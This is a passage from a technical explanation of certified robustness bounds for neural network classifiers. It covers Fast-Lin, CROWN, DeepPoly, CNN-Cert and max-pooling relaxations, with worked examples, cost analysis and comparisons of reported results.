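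Parallel lines are still used where simplicity matters more than the last 20% of tightness. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses them in SecureCROWN, a cryptographic protocol that lets one party with the network and another with the image compute a certified bound together without revealing either. Despite its name, the protocol uses Fast-Lin's slopes, so "CROWN" bounds reported in two papers may come from different lower lines.

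CROWN also handles activation functions that are not piecewise linear, such as the sigmoid and tanh. Both are S-shaped, curving upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. On a range where the curve bends only one way, the line through its endpoints bounds it on one side and a tangent bounds it on the other. If the range spans zero, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at some positive input, which a short binary search finds. Zhang and colleagues report that this adds about 20% to the computing time for ReLU networks.

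### Substituting backwards from the output

The lines bound one ReLU at a time. To bound the margin, start from its formula in terms of the last hidden layer,

margin = a₁ReLU(z₁) + a₂ReLU(z₂) + … + c,

and replace every ReLU by one of its two lines. For a lower bound on the margin, a positive coefficient needs the lower line, because making the ReLU smaller makes that term smaller. A negative coefficient needs the upper line. For an upper bound the choices are reversed.

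The margin now has a lower bound that is linear in the z's, and each z is a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs one layer earlier. Substituting those sums gives an expression of the same form as the first, so the procedure can repeat until only pixels remain. If s and t list the slopes and intercepts of the chosen lines, and z = Wh + b, where h holds the previous layer's outputs, then one step is

a′ = (a ∘ s)W and c′ = c + a·t + (a ∘ s)·b,

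where ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This is close to the calculation of a gradient, which also passes a row of coefficients backwards through the weight matrices. The differences are that undecided ReLUs get a slope between 0 and 1, and that the constants accumulate the cost of the approximation.

When a unit affects the margin along several paths, each substitution adds together its coefficients from those paths, and they may partly cancel before the next relaxation. Interval arithmetic cannot benefit from this cancellation because it immediately replaces units with numerical bounds.

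In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) demonstrate the benefit on a network with two pixels, each between −1 and 1. Its first hidden layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, as in the two-input example. A unit in the next layer adds the two ReLUs. Intervals give an upper bound of 4 and backward substitution gives 3, while the true maximum is 2. Another unit in that layer subtracts the second ReLU from the first, so bounding it from above requires the upper line for the first ReLU and the lower line for the second. With 0 as the lower line, the bound is (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2.

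The same network shows why methods bound the margin instead of each score separately. Its second layer of ReLUs has outputs A and B. One class scores A + B + 1 and the other scores B. Separate bounds put the first score between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2, which only guarantees a difference of at least −1, so the proof fails. If the method treats the difference as the output, B cancels and A + 1 remains. Since A is never negative, the margin is at least 1 and the proof succeeds.

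### Intermediate bounds

The lines for each undecided ReLU depend on its l and u, so the same procedure must first compute these intermediate bounds, one layer at a time. The first hidden layer is a linear function of the pixels, so its ranges are exact, and they determine the lines for the first layer of ReLUs. The method then treats each unit in the second layer as the output and substitutes backwards from it to get its l and u. It repeats this for each later layer until it reaches the margin.

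Computing these ranges takes most of the computation. Carrying one unit's coefficients back through up to m layers of n units each takes on the order of mn² operations. There are about mn units to bound, so the total is on the order of m²n³, as Zhang and colleagues derive for CROWN. A single prediction takes about mn² operations, so the method takes far more computation than a prediction, but its operation count has no exponential term. Zhang and colleagues certify networks with over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

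Singh and colleagues point out that substitution can stop at an earlier layer and use the ranges already known there, which saves time but loses precision. Substituting back through only one layer would be close to interval arithmetic. LeCates and Wu describe another faster variant, CROWN-IBP, which takes all the intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic and substitutes backwards only once, from the margin.

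Loose intermediate bounds also make the method degrade with depth. If the range computed for a unit is too wide, the lines that bound its output are further apart, and the method may treat a ReLU that is always on or always off as undecided. Either error widens the ranges in the next layer. Li and colleagues conclude that this growth prevents linear relaxations from certifying any useful radius on networks of more than about ten layers.

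### From a linear function to a number

Once the substitution reaches the pixels, the margin at any image x in the ball is at least a·x + c, with known a and c. Write x = x₀ + δ, where x₀ is the original image and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ r. Then

a·x + c = a·x₀ + c + a·δ,

and only the last term depends on the perturbation. Hölder's inequality states that |a·δ| ≤ ‖a‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. Since ‖δ‖ₚ is at most r, a·δ is at least −r‖a‖_q, and therefore

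margin ≥ a·x₀ + c − r‖a‖_q.

The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. For the three common norms, a particular perturbation attains the limit:

- For ℓ∞, q is 1. Every pixel moves by r against the sign of its coefficient, and the loss is r times the sum of the absolute coefficients.
- For ℓ2, q is also 2. The perturbation points directly away from a, and the loss is r times the length of a.
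- For ℓ1, q is ∞. The attacker spends the whole budget on the pixel with the largest absolute coefficient.

With two pixels and coefficients 3 and −4, a perturbation of radius r can lower the linear function by at most 7r in the ℓ∞ norm, 5r in ℓ2 and 4r in ℓ1. Some perturbation in each ball achieves this decrease, so this step gives the exact minimum of the linear function over the ball.

The dual norm also makes the method fast. A general minimisation over the ball would require solving an optimisation program for every unit in the network, but with the dual norm each unit needs only one sum. Applying the same formula to a hidden unit gives its intermediate bounds.

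### The two-input network worked in full

The calculation for the ℓ∞ norm has five steps.

1. The coefficients of z1 = x1 + x2 are 1 and 1, with dual norm 2. Starting from (0, 0), z1 therefore lies in [−2r, 2r]. The same holds for z2 = x1 − x2.
2. Both ReLUs are undecided, with l = −2r and u = 2r. The upper line is 2r(z + 2r)/4r, which simplifies to z/2 + r.
3. The margin is 1 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2). Both coefficients are −1, so the lower bound uses the upper line twice: margin ≥ 1 − (z1/2 + r) − (z2/2 + r).
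4. Substituting the inputs gives z1 + z2 = 2·x1, so margin ≥ 1 − 2r − x1. The input x2 has cancelled.
5. The remaining coefficients are −1 and 0, with dual norm 1, so margin ≥ 1 − 3r.

This is positive for every r below 1/3.

| Method | Bound on the rival's score | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4r | 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation | 3r | 0.333 |
| Exact | 2r | 0.5 |

The improvement from 4r to 3r comes entirely from step 4. With intervals, x2 can in effect be r in one unit and −r in the other, while the formulas keep it as one variable, which cancels.

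The remaining error, from 2r to 3r, comes from step 2. The relaxed score is highest where x1 = r. At (r, 0), both ReLUs receive r and output r, but the upper line gives 1.5r for each. At (r, r), the line is exact for the first ReLU, but for the second, whose input is 0, it gives r instead of 0. The two errors add up to r at every point with x1 = r. The calculation doesn't use the lower lines because both coefficients are negative, so Fast-Lin and CROWN certify the same radius here.

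For the same network and the same method of constructing the lines, how much the relaxation loses depends on the norm. For ℓ2, the hidden units range over ±√2·r, the margin is at least 1 − (1 + √2)r, and the certified radius is about 0.414. For ℓ1, they range only over ±r, the margin is at least 1 − 2r, and the certified radius is 0.5. The minimum distortion is 0.5 in all three norms, attained at (0.5, 0), so the ℓ1 bound is exact.

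Fast-Lip, the second algorithm of Weng and colleagues, also certifies 1/3 for the ℓ∞ norm. It bounds how quickly the margin can change and divides the margin at the original image by that bound. Depending on which ReLUs are on, the rival's score changes by up to 2 per unit of x1 and up to 1 per unit of x2. The dual norm adds these rates to 3, and the starting margin is 1, which gives the radius of 1/3. The true maximum rate is 2, because the two extremes never occur together. This overestimate can be severe on larger networks. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues tested, Fast-Lip certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.00008, against 0.00134 for Fast-Lin. Fast-Lip did better than Fast-Lin on some two-layer networks in the ℓ1 norm.

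### Searching for the largest radius

The steps so far either certify a given radius or fail to. CNN-Cert, Fast-Lin and CROWN use bisection to find a certified lower bound on the minimum distortion. They increase the radius if the bound on the margin is positive, decrease it otherwise, and keep halving the interval between the largest radius that succeeded and the smallest that failed.

In the two-input example, the bound is 1 − 3r. The first try, r = 0.5, fails because the bound is −0.5, and the second, r = 0.25, succeeds with a bound of 0.25. Next, 0.375 fails, 0.3125 succeeds, 0.34375 fails and 0.328125 succeeds. This sixth value is within 0.006 of the limit, 1/3.

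Solving 1 − 3r = 0 would have been quicker here, but that works only because the hidden units start at exactly 0, so the slopes of their lines are ½ at every radius. In general, as Boopathy and colleagues stress, a·x₀ + c − r‖a‖_q is not linear in r, because a and c depend on the intermediate bounds, which depend on r.

A single ReLU illustrates this. Suppose its input is 1 + x, with x between −r and r, and we use Fast-Lin's line to bound its output from below. Up to r = 1, the ReLU stays on and the bound is 1 − r. Beyond that, the ReLU can be on or off, with l = 1 − r and u = 1 + r. The lower line then has slope (1 + r)/(2r), and its lowest value is (1 − r²)/(2r), which is not linear in r. At r = 2 this bound is −0.75, whereas 1 − r would give −1. The ReLU's true minimum there is 0. In a deep network, thousands of such changes at different radii combine, and no simple formula for the certified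 radius is available.

With CROWN, a ReLU's lower slope in the deeper layers can switch between 0 and 1 as the radius changes, and the bound on the margin can then jump. In principle, a radius might fail while a slightly larger one succeeds. The method is still sound, because each success proves robustness throughout its ball, including all smaller balls. However, the bisection may stop at a smaller radius than the largest the method could prove.

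Each try repeats the whole calculation, including all the intermediate bounds, so finding a certified radius takes several times as much computation as checking one fixed radius. Certified accuracy requires only the fixed-radius check.

### The same bound as a linear programme

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) approaches these bounds through optimisation, replacing each undecided ReLU with a triangle instead of two lines. The output h must satisfy h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The triangle keeps both extreme lower lines, so it allows fewer false outputs than either line alone. Minimising the margin under these constraints is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and standard solvers can find its exact minimum. The constraints allow everything the real network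 can do, and more, so this minimum is a valid lower bound on the network's true margin.

Solving such a programme for every image and every rival class is slow because it has a variable for every unit. Wong and Kolter use its dual instead. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual maximisation problem, and any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a lower bound on the original minimum. A good guess at the dual solution therefore gives a valid bound, even if it is not optimal.

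Wong and Kolter show that one backward pass through the network produces a feasible dual point. The pass leaves one free number α between 0 and 1 for each undecided ReLU, which serves as the slope of the lower line. They set α to u/(u − l), as Fast-Lin does. Weng and colleagues, who derived Fast-Lin directly from the two lines, observed that both methods compute the same intermediate bounds. CROWN sets every α to 0 or 1, which corresponds to a different dual point.

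*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) explains the agreement. Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly (from Singh and colleagues) are all quick, greedy ways of approximating the solution to the same linear programme. Li and colleagues explain that, as a consequence, no method that relaxes each ReLU separately with linear inequalities can give a tighter bound than the full programme. This limit is known as the convex barrier.

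Solving the linear programmes gives a comparison for measuring how much the shortcut loses. On an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 units, Weng and colleagues obtained an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0308 with Fast-Lin and 0.0339 with a linear-programming method, a loss of 9%. Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds per image and the linear programmes took 20.8 seconds. The loss reached about a third on very small networks in the ℓ2 norm. The shortcut loses nothing in the two-input example, because that calculation uses only upper lines and the triangle has the same upper line. Solving the linear programme exactly would therefore also give 1/3. A tighter bound would require constraints that involve both ReLUs together, or splitting the problem into cases.

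### DeepPoly

Singh and colleagues came to the same method from program analysis, where abstract interpretation means running a program on sets of values instead of single values. For each unit, their method, DeepPoly, stores a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of earlier units, along with the two numbers l and u. For an undecided ReLU, the lower line can be 0, which gives an area of ½·u·(u − l), or z, which gives an area of ½·|l|·(u − l). DeepPoly picks the line with the smaller area. CROWN uses the same rule, and LeCates and Wu treat the two methods as equivalent.

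The paper also explains why DeepPoly keeps only one of the triangle's two lower lines for each ReLU. Suppose a unit adds p ReLU outputs with positive weights. If each output has two lower lines, there are 2ᵖ ways to combine them into a lower bound on the sum, and the number multiplies again at the next layer. Keeping one lower line per ReLU keeps the description at a fixed size. A linear programme can use both lines because its solver handles the inequalities jointly, without listing the combinations.

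For ReLU networks, the main choices are the slope of each lower line and the quality of the intermediate bounds. The methods differ more on other activation functions. For sigmoid and tanh on a range containing zero, DeepPoly draws its lines through the endpoints, using the smaller of the function's slopes at those two points. This needs no search but can leave a wider gap than CROWN's tangents.

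### Current tools

Most users now run this method through a general-purpose library. According to LeCates and Wu, the most widely used is the Python library auto_LiRPA. It computes the bounds inside α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two programs in the two most recent editions of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers. Both programs also divide a problem into cases when the first bound is not good enough. The library's main algorithm is α-CROWN, which starts from CROWN's lower slopes and improves them by gradient steps.

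Luna, which LeCates and Wu released in 2026, implements interval arithmetic, CROWN and α-CROWN in C++, so that verifiers written in other languages can call it without starting Python. It reads a trained network in the common ONNX file format. An interval pass first finds the ReLUs that are certainly on or off. Backward passes then tighten the ranges of the undecided units, skipping layers that have none. A last pass bounds the combinations of outputs that the user specifies, such as the margins.

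Luna supports fully connected and convolutional layers, batch normalisation, ReLUs, sigmoids, additions and reshaping. It handles networks whose layers branch and merge, such as those with residual connections, by collecting the coefficients from every branch before moving further back. It bounds sigmoids with CROWN's fixed lines rather than optimised slopes, and its list of supported operations does not include max-pooling. On the VNN-COMP 2025 benchmarks that it supports, Luna's bounds were at least as tight as auto_LiRPA's, and it ran faster overall. LeCates and Wu attribute part of the difference in tightness to implementation choices that descriptions of α-CROWN leave open, such as how to update intermediate bounds while optimising the slopes. A certified radius therefore depends on the software as well as the algorithm, although any correctly computed radius is a valid lower bound.

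## CNN-Cert: extending the bounds to convolutional networks

Fast-Lin and CROWN were designed for fully connected layers, which multiply the previous layer's outputs by a weight matrix. A convolution is also linear, so it has an equivalent matrix. In 2018, the usual way to certify a convolutional network was to write out that matrix in full.

Treating a convolutional layer as a fully connected one wastes a lot of computation. In the smallest convolutional network that Boopathy and colleagues tested on MNIST, five 3-by-3 filters slide over a 28-by-28 image. Each filter fits in 26 × 26 positions, so the layer has 3,380 units. The equivalent matrix has 3,380 rows and 784 columns, or about 2.65 million entries. Each unit depends on only nine pixels, so at most 30,420 entries are non-zero. These contain at most 45 different weights, because every position uses the same filters.

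The existing methods also covered few types of layer. Fast-Lin and the dual method of Wong and Kolter handled only ReLUs. CROWN added other activation functions, but none of the three handled max pooling or the skip connections of residual networks. Dvijotham and colleagues' dual method covered pooling, but they had not yet released their code. CNN-Cert keeps the backward substitution of Fast-Lin and CROWN but rewrites each step to apply directly to convolutions, batch normalisation, residual blocks and pooling.

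### Bounding a convolution by convolutions

The basic unit is an activation followed by a convolution, Φʳ = Wʳ ∗ σ(Φʳ⁻¹) + bʳ. Each activation has an input y with a known range [l, u], and two lines enclose its output:

α_L(y + β_L) ≤ σ(y) ≤ α_U(y + β_U).

For an undecided ReLU, the upper line has α_U = u/(u − l) and β_U = −l. The lower line has β_L = 0, and Fast-Lin and CROWN choose its slope α_L differently.

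As before, an upper bound uses the upper line where a weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. Let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Then

Φʳ ≤ A_U ∗ Φʳ⁻¹ + B_U,

where, for an output at position x and a filter entry at offset i,

A_U(x, i) = W⁺(i) · α_U(x + i) + W⁻(i) · α_L(x + i),

B_U = W⁺ ∗ (α_U ∘ β_U) + W⁻ ∗ (α_L ∘ β_L) + bʳ.

The convolution also sums over the index for the filters, which these formulas omit. Exchanging U and L gives the lower bound. If the filter skips positions or the image has a padded border, only the indexing changes.

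A one-dimensional example shows how the bounding filter can differ between positions. Suppose the filter is (1, −2) and three neighbouring inputs have ranges y₁ in [−1, 3], y₂ in [−2, 2] and y₃ in [1, 4]. The filter's first output is ReLU(y₁) − 2·ReLU(y₂). With 0.75(y₁ + 1) as the upper line for ReLU(y₁) and y₂ as the lower line for ReLU(y₂), the upper bound is 0.75·y₁ − 2·y₂ + 0.75. At the next position, the output is ReLU(y₂) − 2·ReLU(y₃), and the upper bound is 0.5·y₂ − 2·y₃ + 1. The bounding filter is therefore (0.75, −2) at the first position and (0.5, −2) at the second, although the original filter is the same at both.

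CNN-Cert's bound keeps the small window of a convolution, which reduces the computation. It needs a separate set of weights at each position, however, because neighbouring units can have different ranges.

If Φʳ⁻¹ is itself the output of a convolution, substituting its formula gives

Φʳ ≤ (A_U ∗ Wʳ⁻¹) ∗ σ(Φʳ⁻²) + A_U ∗ bʳ⁻¹ + B_U.

This has the same form as the original layer, with a new filter and constant, so the step can be repeated until the bound depends only on the input pixels. The filter widens each time. Two 3-by-3 filters combine into one 5-by-5 filter, and seven combine into one 15-by-15 filter. The dual norm then converts the linear function into a numerical bound, and bisection finds the radius, exactly as for a dense network.

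Boopathy and colleagues describe a final test that checks whether the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of the rival. This test is usually looser than bounding the difference between the two scores directly.

### Batch normalisation and residual blocks

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network to keep training stable. During training, the scale depends on the other images in the batch. After training, the layer computes γ(Φ − μ)/√(s² + ε) + β, where μ and s² are the mean and variance recorded in training, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. These values are all fixed, so the layer is linear, its upper and lower bounds coincide, and it adds no looseness of its own. Operations used only in training, such as dropout, do not affect the calculation.

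A residual block adds its input back to its output. In the version that CNN-Cert handles, the block computes

Φʳ⁺¹ = Wʳ⁺¹ ∗ Φʳ + bʳ⁺¹ and Φʳ⁺² = Wʳ⁺² ∗ σ(Φʳ⁺¹) + bʳ⁺² + Φʳ.

Bounding the activation and the second convolution as before gives tensors A and B. Substituting the formula for Φʳ⁺¹ then gives

Φʳ⁺² ≤ (A ∗ Wʳ⁺¹ + I) ∗ Φʳ + A ∗ bʳ⁺¹ + B,

where I is the identity, the filter that returns its input unchanged. The skip connection costs one addition.

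The method does this addition before it computes any numerical range, which can make the bound tighter. For example, a block with one input x between −1 and 1 might output x + ReLU(−x). The upper line for the ReLU is 0.5 − 0.5x. Adding x gives 0.5 + 0.5x, which is at most 1, the block's true maximum. Bounding x and the ReLU separately would give 1 for each, so 2 in total.

### Max pooling

A max-pooling layer divides its input into small windows, often 2 by 2, and keeps only the largest value in each. The maximum is a non-linear function of several inputs, so CNN-Cert needs planes rather than lines to bound it above and below. Average pooling is linear and needs no relaxation.

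Suppose that the n inputs of a window have ranges [lᵢ, uᵢ], and first discard any input that can never be the largest. CNN-Cert's upper bound is

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ γ + Σ (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − γ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

If one input is at its upper limit uᵢ and all the others are at their lower limits, the right-hand side equals uᵢ, which is the true maximum. The plane therefore touches the function at n corners of the box of possible inputs, whatever the value of γ. CNN-Cert starts from the value that makes the slopes add up to 1,

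γ₀ = (Σ uᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ) − 1) / Σ 1/(uᵢ − lᵢ),

and, if γ₀ is below the largest lᵢ or above the smallest uᵢ, moves it to that limit. This keeps every slope between 0 and 1.

The proof that the bound holds everywhere uses the fractions (xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ), which measure how far each input is along its range. If they add up to 1, the point is a weighted average of the n corners, and the plane is above the maximum because the maximum is a convex function. If they add up to more than 1, lowering the inputs other than the largest until the sum is 1 leaves the maximum unchanged and can only lower the plane's value, so the plane was already high enough. If they add up to less than 1, raising the largest input until the sum is 1 raises the maximum by the same amount and the plane's value by no more than that, so again the plane was already high enough.

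For two inputs, let x₁ lie in [0, 4] and x₂ in [2, 6]. Then γ₀ = (1 + 1.5 − 1)/(0.25 + 0.25) = 3, which is within the limits of 2 and 4. The slopes are (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25 and (6 − 3)/4 = 0.75, and the upper bound is

0.25·x₁ + 0.75·x₂ + 1.5.

The upper bound equals the true maximum at (4, 2) and (0, 6), and is 1 too high at (0, 2) and (4, 6). The lower bound uses the same slopes without the constant, 0.25·x₁ + 0.75·x₂. This is a weighted average of the inputs, so it can't exceed the larger one. If the slopes no longer add up to 1 after moving γ₀, the lower bound also needs a constant, which CNN-Cert computes from the limits of the ranges.

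With two inputs, a simpler derivation gives the same result. The maximum of x₁ and x₂ is x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and here x₂ − x₁ lies in [−2, 6]. Fast-Lin's parallel lines for that ReLU are 0.75z + 1.5 and 0.75z, and substituting z = x₂ − x₁ gives exactly CNN-Cert's two planes. CROWN would instead use z as the lower line, because 6 is larger than |−2|, which would make the lower bound x₂. On average over the box, x₂ is half a unit higher than CNN-Cert's lower bound, so CNN-Cert's pooling bounds could be improved even in this small case.

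### In what sense Fast-Lin and CROWN are special cases

A fully connected layer is a convolution whose filter covers the whole input, so CNN-Cert's formulas also apply to dense networks. The formulas reduce to Fast-Lin with parallel lines and to CROWN with CROWN's lines. In the experiments, the two settings are called CNN-Cert-Relu and CNN-Cert-Ada, where "Ada" stands for the adaptive lower slope.

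CNN-Cert and CROWN should certify the same radius when they use the same bounding lines. In a test on an eight-layer convolutional network for MNIST with the same lines, both certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0237. CNN-Cert's convolutional formulas made the calculation faster, taking 18 seconds per image, compared with 208 seconds for CROWN on the equivalent dense network.

CNN-Cert certified larger radii than CROWN for some other activation functions, but only because Boopathy and colleagues bounded those functions with better lines. The gains on the same architecture were 2% for the sigmoid, 62% to 111% for the arctangent and 146% to 260% for tanh, depending on the norm. They state that the two methods certify the same radius for these functions too when the lines are identical. Computing times were nearly the same for all the activation functions, between 18 and 20 seconds.

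### What the calculation costs

Boopathy and colleagues give the cost of certifying a purely convolutional network as O(r²m⁶k⁴n³), where

- r is the width and height of the input in pixels,
- m is the number of layers,
- k is the width and height of each filter,
- n is the number of filters in each layer.

The filters move one pixel at a time. For the equivalent dense network, CNN-Cert gives a count of O(r⁶m²n³). This agrees with the earlier count for CROWN, which was m²N³ for m layers of N units, because N is about r²n here.

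The paper does not derive the figure for CNN-Cert, but it is easy to see where it comes from. In the dense calculation, the factor r⁶ is a product of three counts of positions, each equal to r²: the units whose ranges the method wants, the units in the current formula for each of them, and the units one layer further back that replace them. CNN-Cert must still bound units at all r² positions. But the formula for any one unit involves only a window of the image, at most mk pixels wide. Replacing the other two factors of r² by (mk)² gives r²(mk)⁴m²n³, which is the stated cost. Dividing the dense cost by it leaves

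r⁶m²n³ / (r²m⁶k⁴n³) = (r/mk)⁴.

For a four-layer MNIST network with 3-by-3 filters, the ratio is (28/12)⁴, or about 30. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it is (32/21)⁴, or about 5.4. The table compares the ratio with measured speed-ups for networks with five filters per layer. Each range covers the three norms. The last column refers to a version of Fast-Lin that Boopathy and colleagues wrote, which stores only the non-zero matrix entries.

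| Network | (r/mk)⁴ | Speed-up over Fast-Lin | Speed-up over sparse Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 474 | 12 to 14 | 21 to 25 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 30 | 3.9 to 10.5 | 1.9 to 5.2 |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 5.9 | 5.5 to 5.6 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 1.9 | 3.4 to 8.8 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 21 | 9.5 to 12.2 | 2.8 to 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 5.4 | 4.5 to 5.2 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

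The advantage shrinks with depth, roughly as the formula predicts, because the window eventually covers the whole image. The ratio falls to 1 at mk = r, which is about nine layers for MNIST. The close match for the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network is partly coincidence, since the formulas leave out constant factors. For the shallowest networks, the formula predicts a much larger advantage than CNN-Cert achieves. CNN-Cert takes only about 0.06 seconds per image on the two-layer network, so fixed overheads probably account for much of that time.

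The exponent of m also looks too pessimistic. Going from four to eight layers on MNIST raised CNN-Cert's time in the ℓ2 norm from 0.88 to 14.1 seconds, a factor of 16, whereas m⁶ would give 64. One reason is that the count includes (mk)² positions for the step back to the previous layer, although a single filter covers only k² of them. Using k² instead would make the count grow as m⁴, which gives 16. The later layers of these networks are also smaller, which lowers the time further, so the exact match may be partly coincidental.

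CNN-Cert's largest speed-up over the original Fast-Lin was 17 times, on a three-layer MNIST network in the ℓ1 norm (0.26 seconds against 4.43). Much of this advantage disappears when Fast-Lin uses sparse matrices, which don't store zeros. On networks with seven or eight layers and 20 filters per layer, CNN-Cert was slower than the sparse version. It took 422 seconds per image on the eight-layer MNIST network, about 1.7 times as long as sparse Fast-Lin.

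Boopathy and colleagues also describe the computation required as similar to that of running the network. It is polynomial, unlike the worst case of an exact search, but their comparison understates it. Running the network takes about r²mk²n² operations, and by their formula certification takes about m⁵k²n times as many, which is a factor of 46,080 for four layers of five 3-by-3 filters.

CNN-Cert reaches its practical limit on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 colour photographs in 200 classes. On a seven-layer network, it took about an hour and a half per image (5,344 to 5,492 seconds) and certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0003.

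### Bound sizes compared with other certification methods

The averages in these experiments come from ten test images, each with a randomly chosen target class, because some of the competing methods were too slow to run on more. Repeating two of the experiments with 100 images changed CNN-Cert's average radii by 1% to 4%.

On purely convolutional ReLU networks, CNN-Cert with adaptive slopes certified radii 11% to 36% larger than Fast-Lin's. The gain comes entirely from CROWN's choice of lower line. The gain was largest on the biggest MNIST network, with eight layers of 20 filters, where the ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.0112 to 0.0147. On small dense networks with 20 units per layer, it was only 2% to 4%.

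The adaptive slope usually increases the certified radius but isn't guaranteed to. On residual networks with two, three or four blocks, it raised the radii by 4% to 23%. With five blocks, it lowered the average ℓ2 radius from 0.0361 to 0.0283 (22%) and the ℓ1 radius from 0.0756 to 0.0525 (31%). Choosing the line with the smaller area minimises the error of each ReLU separately, but on the five-block network it made the final bound worse. Since the radii with and without the adaptive slope are both valid, a user can compute both and keep the larger.

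The other main comparison is with Dual-LP, a linear-programming method that solves the dual of Wong and Kolter's linear programme for each image. The results below are for the four-layer MNIST network with five filters per layer.

| Norm | CNN-Cert radius | Dual-LP radius | CNN-Cert time | Dual-LP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.0491 | 0.0456 | 2.33 s | 853 s |
| ℓ2 | 0.1793 | 0.1653 | 0.88 s | 236 s |
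| ℓ1 | 0.3363 | 0.3121 | 0.86 s | 228 s |

CNN-Cert was 265 to 366 times faster than Dual-LP, and its radii were about 8% larger. The factor of 366 is approximate, because CNN-Cert's ℓ∞ time on this network varies between 0.98 and 2.33 seconds across the paper's tables. Dual-LP was too slow to run on the larger convolutional networks.

CNN-Cert's larger certified radii are surprising because of the convex barrier: no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can do better than the full linear programme, provided the programme's intermediate bounds are at least as good as the method's. The likely explanation is that this condition wasn't met. CNN-Cert computes its intermediate bounds with adaptive slopes, which usually give narrower ranges than the Fast-Lin slopes used in Wong and Kolter's formulation. Boopathy and colleagues don't discuss this.

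The results on small dense networks fit this explanation. In a two-layer network, the inputs to the hidden units are linear functions of the pixels, so both methods have exact ranges for them and Dual-LP should do at least as well as CNN-Cert. On a two-layer MNIST network with 20 hidden units, Dual-LP's average radius was 0.9312 in the ℓ2 norm, against 0.7892 for CNN-Cert, and 5.76 against 5.45 in ℓ1. In ℓ∞ the two were almost equal. With a third layer, Dual-LP was still ahead, but by less (0.7179 against 0.6464 in ℓ2). CNN-Cert's 8% advantage on the four-layer convolutional network therefore probably has more to do with how Dual-LP got its intermediate bounds than with linear programming itself.

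### Tighter bounds for max pooling

CNN-Cert certified much smaller radii on networks with max pooling. For a LeNet-style network, an early convolutional design for reading digits, the average ℓ∞ radius was 0.0120 with pooling and 0.0273 without it. Boopathy and colleagues suggested that such differences reveal a relation between architecture and certified robustness. But the network with pooling may have been no less robust, and its certified radius may have been smaller only because CNN-Cert's bound for pooling was loose.

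That bound gets worse as the window grows. Suppose all four inputs of a 2-by-2 window lie in [0, 1]. Then γ₀ is 0.75, every slope is 0.25, and the upper bound is 0.25 times the sum of the inputs plus 0.75. This bound is 1.75 when all four inputs are 1, and it averages 1.25 over the box. The maximum never exceeds 1, so a constant upper bound of 1 would be tighter on average.

MaxLin, from Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaces CNN-Cert's planes and leaves the rest of the calculation as it was. Let i be the input with the largest upper limit and j the one with the second largest. If lᵢ ≥ uⱼ, input i is always the largest, and both bounds are exactly xᵢ. Otherwise, the upper bound is

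uⱼ + (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ),

which depends on a single input and never exceeds uᵢ, the highest value the maximum can take. The lower bound is the input whose range has the highest midpoint. For two inputs, this is the lower bound that CROWN's slope would give.

Ti-Lin, by an overlapping group of researchers, uses the same lower bound, but its upper bound depends on the two inputs with the largest upper limits. The current version of *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that no other pair of planes encloses a smaller volume around the maximum. For the earlier example, with x₁ in [0, 4] and x₂ in [2, 6], the three upper bounds compare as follows:

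| Upper bound | At (0, 2) | At (4, 2) | At (0, 6) | At (4, 6) | Average over the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Cert: 0.25·x₁ + 0.75·x₂ + 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| MaxLin: 0.5·x₂ + 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Ti-Lin: 0.5·x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| True maximum | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4.08 |

All three averages are equal. For MaxLin and Ti-Lin, this holds for any window size whenever more than one input can be the largest, because the average of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre, and both upper bounds equal (uᵢ + uⱼ)/2 there. MaxLin's planes therefore enclose the same minimal volume as Ti-Lin's, and the proof of optimality does not favour either. MaxLin is exact when all the inputs are high, whereas in this example Ti-Lin is exact when they are all low.

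Which plane is better depends on the layers around the pooling layer. Pooling usually follows an activation, and the verifier has already replaced each undecided ReLU with an upper line that may be too high. Suppose x₁ is the output of a ReLU whose input lies in [−4, 4]. When that input is 0, the upper line gives 2 instead of 0. Ti-Lin's plane has a coefficient of 0.5 on x₁, so it adds half of this error to the bound, while CNN-Cert's adds a quarter. MaxLin's plane has no x₁ term, so it adds none.

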